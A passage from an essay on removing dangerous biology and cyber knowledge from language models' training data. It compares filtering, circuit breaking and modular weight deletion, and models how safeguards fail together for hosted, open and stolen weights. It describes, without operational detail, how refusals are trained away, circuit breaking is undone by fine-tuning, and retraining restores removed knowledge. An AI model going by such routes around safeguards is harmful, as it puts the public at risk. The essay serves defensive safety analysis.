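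Suppression can do at least as well as filtering in tests of the original model but be less durable. EleutherAI compared its filters with *circuit breaking*, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity when a hazardous subject comes up. Circuit breaking gave slightly lower scores on multiple-choice questions about biological threats, so an auditor who tested only the original model would have preferred it. But it quickly stopped working when EleutherAI trained the model on harmless Wikipedia text, and any customer who adapts a model for ordinary work might do something similar by accident.

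### Knowledge in a removable part

Shilov and colleagues tried to get around the problem by controlling where the model stores hazardous knowledge in the first place. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, reserves a small block of weights in each layer of the model for the subject that the developer wants to remove:

1. When the model reads text labelled as hazardous, training changes only the reserved weights.
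2. When it reads text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
3. When it reads text without a reliable label, training can change all the weights.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This method keeps most of the dangerous knowledge in one place from the start, whereas unlearning has to find knowledge that is already scattered through a model. It can also work when a filter misses some documents, because once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in a subject, training on unlabelled text about that subject mostly changes those weights too.

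In one test, researchers trained a model on English and Spanish stories, with the Spanish standing in for hazardous knowledge. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the weights reserved for Spanish, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million Spanish tokens. With a normal filter, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabeled tokens.

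They also removed biology from the Wikipedia model, which had 254 million weights. The resulting model had less biology knowledge than models trained with either of two document filters, and it kept more of the related medicine and chemistry than the model trained with the stricter filter. It took about as long to relearn biology as the filtered models did. The method made training 5 to 6 per cent less efficient.

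These models are very small, and Spanish and general biology are only stand-ins for weapons knowledge. The researchers also measured how well the models predicted text, not whether anyone could use them to do something dangerous.

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to four subjects. They gave a model with 800 million weights separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language they used to represent specialised code. A developer can switch on any combination of modules, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model. When half of the training text had no labels, the model without a subject's module predicted text on that subject as well as an ordinary model that was 60 per cent of the way through training. A model trained with ordinary filtering did as well as one that was 85 per cent of the way through, so it had learned more of the knowledge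 that was meant to be left out.

A developer could therefore train one model, give virologists the complete version and delete the virology module from the version that helps with homework. Deleting the module is an attempt to eliminate the hazard, and someone who steals the homework version doesn't get the module. Switching the module off for some users without deleting it is a mitigation, like the least-privilege design of Rauba and colleagues.

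Some researchers would rather not remove the knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes putting a special marker before hazardous sentences during further pretraining, because unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge and hazardous science shares so much with harmless science. These concerns are fair, but the model still learns the hazardous material. Chen and colleagues warn that jailbreaks might bring it out, so marking only mitigates the hazard.

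### What developers disclose

Several large developers have said they filter training data for safety, but they have published very little about how much they remove or what difference it makes.

The gpt-oss models, whose weights OpenAI released in August 2025, are among the better documented. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mentions the filters reused from GPT-4o, but its passage on pretraining gives neither the amount removed nor a comparison with an unfiltered model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) adds that OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets, which reduces a hazard but doesn't eliminate it.

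OpenAI also trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" threshold. This is good evidence about the finished model, and much more than most developers of open-weight models provide. But it doesn't show that the filter worked, because the model might have stayed below the threshold without any filtering. Only a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the filter could show whether filtering made the difference.

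OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) lists weapons information, child sexual abuse material, hateful content and violence among the material that classifiers removed from the training data. OpenAI describes this filtering as an additional layer of defence. It believes most of the effective mitigation happens after pretraining, because filtering "alone cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". That is true, but this limitation matters less for knowledge of how to make a nerve agent, which is not a very nuanced harm.

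Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) mentions "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data for its open-weight models, but that passage doesn't specify what was removed. Anthropic's description of how it trained Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including classification, which can be used to remove weapons material but also spam or bad writing.

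More recent documents suggest that frontier models still contain a great deal of dual-use knowledge. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, describes safeguards that stop the model from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* from SecureBio, a biosecurity group, gives more direct evidence. SecureBio tested OpenAI's model with the biological content filters switched off and found it highly capable on every one of its biology benchmarks. This shows that the model had the ability and that output filters restricted the public's access to it, but not whether OpenAI's data filtering was light, ineffective or absent.

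OpenAI credits changes in its pretraining data with some of the improvement in the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model this autumn. Alignment concerns how a model behaves, so this claim doesn't show whether OpenAI also left out hazardous biology. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the newer company Thinking Machines Lab, describes research into whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence.

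Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune in 2025 that the large companies "are incredibly secretive" about pretraining, and attributed this to competition and worries about copyright. Those are reasons to keep a dataset private, but a company could publish the share of documents it removed and the test scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model without revealing any of the documents.

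Training the unfiltered model would be the expensive part, but comparing a smaller pair of models would still be informative. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, which would cost about $8.4 million at $4 an hour. The smaller one, with 21 billion weights, took a little over a tenth as many. For roughly $900,000, OpenAI could have trained an unfiltered version of the smaller model, three times the size of EleutherAI's models, and measured its filter's effect.

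## What does removal add when safeguards are needed anyway?

Removing dangerous knowledge makes a model less useful to an attacker who gets past its safeguards. This adds little protection if the developer hosts the model and the safeguards rarely fail together. It adds much more if the safeguards share a weakness, and it may be the main protection left once other people have the weights.

### The redundancy argument

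The filtering experiments mostly tested what a model had learned, but a chatbot with web access can also look things up. In an online forum discussion of data filtering, a participant used this fact to argue that removal is redundant:

1. Suppose a perfect filter keeps all dangerous knowledge out of a model and leaves everything else intact.
2. The model can still use dangerous information that it finds by searching or that a user puts in the prompt.
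3. To prevent this, the developer has to train the model not to help, or monitor how people use it.
4. If those measures work, they will also stop a model that already has the knowledge from sharing it, so the developer doesn't need the filter.

The participant was trying to understand a decision by Anthropic. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards there, had written on X that the company looked into filtering out knowledge of chemical and biological weapons and decided it wasn't the right approach. Removing only the text directly about weapons had a fairly small effect. A larger effect would probably have required removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, making the models much less useful to scientists. Wei also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research.

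This is much less encouraging than the 33 per cent reduction that Chen and colleagues reported from the same company, and Wei gave no figures to explain the difference. Others in the discussion asked how careful the filtering had been, whether Anthropic had replaced the missing text with harmless science, and which tests it had used. One participant reported that Anthropic had filtered some weapons material out of the training data for Claude Opus 4, hoping to keep the model below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, but still couldn't be sure it was.

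If that account is right, Anthropic was asking whether removal could replace its safeguards. A filter that can't replace them can still be worth using alongside them.

### Can a model use what it never learned?

A filtered model can still answer biology questions, at least when it is given text that contains the answer. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers, then gave its models each question together with the abstract. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well.

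This test was easy because EleutherAI had asked for questions that a non-expert could answer trivially from the abstract. It shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a paragraph. A real weapons project would involve combining many sources, noticing where they conflict and realising what they leave out. The test didn't measure how well a model can do that without any background in the subject.

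EleutherAI added in a footnote that a model with a search tool probably gives an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could use the search tool directly. This argument was reasonable in the summer of 2025, when chatbots mostly summarised what they found. It is much less convincing now that models work for hours on their own. One of the researchers has since said the footnote was based too much on the chatbots of the time.

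Looking things up still takes some skill, because someone has to ask the right question, judge which sources are reliable and spot the mistakes in them. A model trained on the subject can do this for a novice, but one without that training starts with many of the same gaps in knowledge as the novice.

This advantage may not last. *On excluding dangerous information from training* argues that exclusion delays the hazard until a model is good enough to find the missing information or invent it. For anything on the open web, much of that delay has already passed. Roland and colleagues found that filtering works better in larger models, but they note that the larger filtered models were still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than the smaller ones.

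### Do safeguards that stop lookups make removal redundant?

The redundancy argument is right that a developer who filters the training data still needs safeguards for information supplied to the model later. The developer can control some of that supply. For example, EleutherAI suggests connecting a hosted model to databases of dual-use knowledge only when it is working for a trusted user. But other users can still paste in their own documents.

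Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous subjects, made models less likely to answer EleutherAI's questions correctly even when they were given an abstract containing the answer. The filter was weak against such pasted documents, but it withstood the further training that quickly undid circuit breaking. Using both also gave better protection than either alone against some other attacks.

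Real safeguards stop some attempts and miss others, and removal reduces what an attacker gains from the attempts that get through. The argument overlooks this when it assumes that safeguards either work or don't. Siddiqui and colleagues make a similar point in reply to people who call removal futile. They accept that removal may not stop an attacker with unlimited resources, but argue that making the knowledge harder to extract is worthwhile because most realistic attackers have limited resources.

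Removal can also help the safeguards, because users have to supply the missing information themselves. A reply posted under a summary of the modular training method by Roland and colleagues points out that a company hosting a model can monitor this information and flag it before the model gives dangerous instructions. Supplying it also costs more, because the model might have to read millions of tokens of virology first. All that text gives the monitor much more to examine than the one-line question a user might ask a model that already knows the subject.

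But honest virologists also upload small collections of papers, so a monitor that treats every batch of virology papers as suspicious would annoy the people with the best reasons to use the model.

### When safeguards fail together

Suppose the invented chatbot company protects its model with refusals, an output filter and monitoring, and each of them misses 10 per cent of harmful attempts. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

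0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Out of 10,000 attempts, 10 succeed.

Now suppose that one attempt in twenty defeats all three safeguards at once, perhaps because the company developed them using the same collection of harmful requests, so they share its gaps. That lets 500 attempts through. Each safeguard also misses another 500 for reasons specific to it, but these misses seldom coincide, so they add only one or two successes. In total, about 501 attempts succeed, or 5 per cent.

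A tester who checked each safeguard separately would find a 10 per cent miss rate in both cases. The fifty-fold difference would show up only if the tester attacked all three together.

Next, suppose the company also removes enough knowledge to halve the model's usefulness to an attacker. The comparison below sets removal against a fourth safeguard that also misses 10 per cent of attempts and has the same shared weakness, if there is one. Each success against the original model counts as 1 unit of help.

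| Protection | Help to attackers if failures are independent | Help to attackers if one attempt in twenty defeats every safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Three safeguards | 10 units | 501 units |
| Three safeguards and a fourth | 1 unit | 500 units |
| Three safeguards and removal | 5 units | 251 units |

Removal halves the total either way, but it prevents 5 units of help when failures are independent and about 250 when they are shared. A fourth safeguard would be a better choice than removal if failures are independent, but almost useless if they are shared.

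Halving the help doesn't necessarily halve the harm. A novice who needs every step of a long procedure might get nowhere with half of them, while an expert might fill in the rest from memory. Some attackers could also supply the missing information themselves, and if half of the successful ones could, removal would leave 376 units instead of 251.

Removal and safeguards tend to fail for different reasons, as Siddiqui and colleagues point out. For example, an outage that disables every filter on the company's service doesn't put the missing documents back into the model.

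But removal and safeguards can still share failures. None of the defences that EleutherAI tested, alone or combined, held up against an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the information. A company can also create a shared weakness by using the same kind of classifier to screen its training data and its model's answers, as Anthropic's experiments suggest it might. If the classifier misses a certain kind of dangerous text, the model learns from that text and the output filter lets through answers that contain it. A company that wants credit for both measures should build them differently and test them together.

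### Hosted, open and stolen models

The same set of mitigations can deserve a great deal of credit in one setting and almost none in another.

| Mitigation | Hosted by the developer | Open weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge | Works | Works until someone restores the knowledge | Works until someone restores the knowledge |
| Refusals | Work against many users | Anyone can train them away | The thief can train them away |
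| Output filters and monitoring | Work | The developer can't enforce them | The thief can run the model without them |
| Access limits | Work | None, once anyone can download the model | None on the stolen copy |
| Later fixes | Reach everyone who uses the service | Reach only people who choose to update | Don't reach the stolen copy |

When a company hosts its model, it can use every mitigation and count whatever risk reduction its safeguards achieve when testers attack them together. Removal is then a second line of protection, and its value depends mostly on how often the safeguards all fail at the same time.

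A company that releases a model's weights can count on little besides removal to keep the model safe. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* quotes Amodei's warning that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". Siddiqui and colleagues consider control over the training data the most robust protection for such models.

Even so, removal deserves credit only for the protection that remains after someone tries to restore the knowledge. The computing time needed to restore it was cheap in EleutherAI's case, and one skilled person could share the restored model with everyone else.

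Releasing a model's weights is irreversible, which matters most where defences are slow. Anthropic wrote in a July 2026 statement on open-weight models that a capable model might quickly help someone weaponise a virus, while mounting a defence could take years. A developer who discovers only after release that an open model knows dangerous biology can do little about it. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition* reports that Amodei pointed to the company's modular method, described by Roland and colleagues, as a promising way to make open models safer. The developer would delete the dangerous modules before releasing the weights.

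Tests of open and hosted models are easy to misread for the same reason. In July, British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shortly before its weights became public. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the most recent frontier models. On 41 tasks involving flaws in the engine that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest comparison models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

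However, TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the institutes tested the American models with their system safeguards off, although the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The test therefore compares what thieves would get from each model and overstates what ordinary users can get from the American ones. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Britain's AI Security Institute puts open models four to seven months behind but still sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in their growing hacking ability.

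A thief who steals a hosted model's weights can use it almost as if it were an open model. Suppose the chatbot's knowledge would carry 1,000 units of risk a year without protection, and the safeguards on the company's service reduce that to 10. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that thieves get the weights and use the model freely, theft adds 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 units on average, which is twice the risk from the service itself and brings the total to 30.

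Making the service's safeguards ten times better would reduce the total from 30 to 21. Removing half of the hazard would reduce it to 15, because removal also affects the stolen copy. But people who can steal a company's weights can probably retrain a model as well. If they restored everything that was removed, removal would lower only the risk from the service, and the total would be 25. Removal therefore helps more if the likely danger is a leak to many unskilled people than if it is theft by a well-funded group. Better security helps in both cases, since it reduces the chance that anyone gets the weights.

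### What removal costs

Developers' biggest worry about removal is the loss of legitimate uses. Wei's account of Anthropic's decision depends heavily on this worry, because a model without much of biology would be a poor assistant for a biologist.

This objection and the redundancy argument can't both apply in full. If a model can use supplied information as well as what it learned in training, a vaccine researcher can supply the missing papers and lose little. If supplied information is a poor substitute, the researcher loses more, but so does the attacker.

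The researcher also knows which papers to supply and would notice a wrong answer, while the attacker who most worried Anthropic in its ASL-3 report had no expertise. With restricted databases, an idea from EleutherAI, a company can use this difference by giving researchers the missing material without putting it in everyone's model. The tool would still be slower and less convenient for researchers, and it might be much worse for work that depends on years of background knowledge.

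A company could train a separate model for researchers, but Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls this prohibitively expensive for frontier models. It describes filtering as "a blunt instrument" because each training run produces one fixed set of abilities. In experiments by Roland and colleagues, modular training produced five versions of a model with a fifth of the computation that filtering needed. If each run cost €10 million, the five versions would cost €10 million instead of €50 million. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its commercial models and isn't sure it ever will. The company also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

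Mistakes in a data filter take longer to correct than mistakes in an output filter. When a company learns of a new threat, it can update the classifier that screens answers and leave the model unchanged. If it discovers that the training data contained the wrong documents, it may have to train the model again. This is a strong reason to keep output filters even after removing what one can from the training data, but a weaker reason to skip data filtering, because a company that is about to train a new model anyway pays only for the filtering, which costs little compared with training.

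Some of those mistakes will be mislabelled documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtering could still work with imperfect labels if the researchers used enough computing power in training. But Roland and colleagues list non-random errors as an open problem. A real classifier may miss the same kind of document every time, so the model could learn one dangerous topic thoroughly even if the filter's average accuracy is high.

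Removal can also make a company overconfident. Anthropic acknowledges that refusals and classifiers are hard to make robust without making the model worse at harmless requests, so a company that has filtered its data will be tempted to relax these safeguards. Some relaxation may be sensible. But if removal has halved the help an attacker gets from each successful attempt, relaxing the safeguards enough to double the number of successful attempts cancels the whole benefit.

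Moonshot's next model shows how easily people could overestimate what removal has achieved. In October, AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model whose weights it planned to publish. Moonshot had removed cybersecurity material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general programming skill. It also published a comparison with a version that had no such mitigation, which few developers do.

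The unmitigated version of the model scored 90.5 per cent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and the filtered version scored 81 per cent, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still succeeded about nine-tenths as often as before and remained better at hacking than its predecessor.
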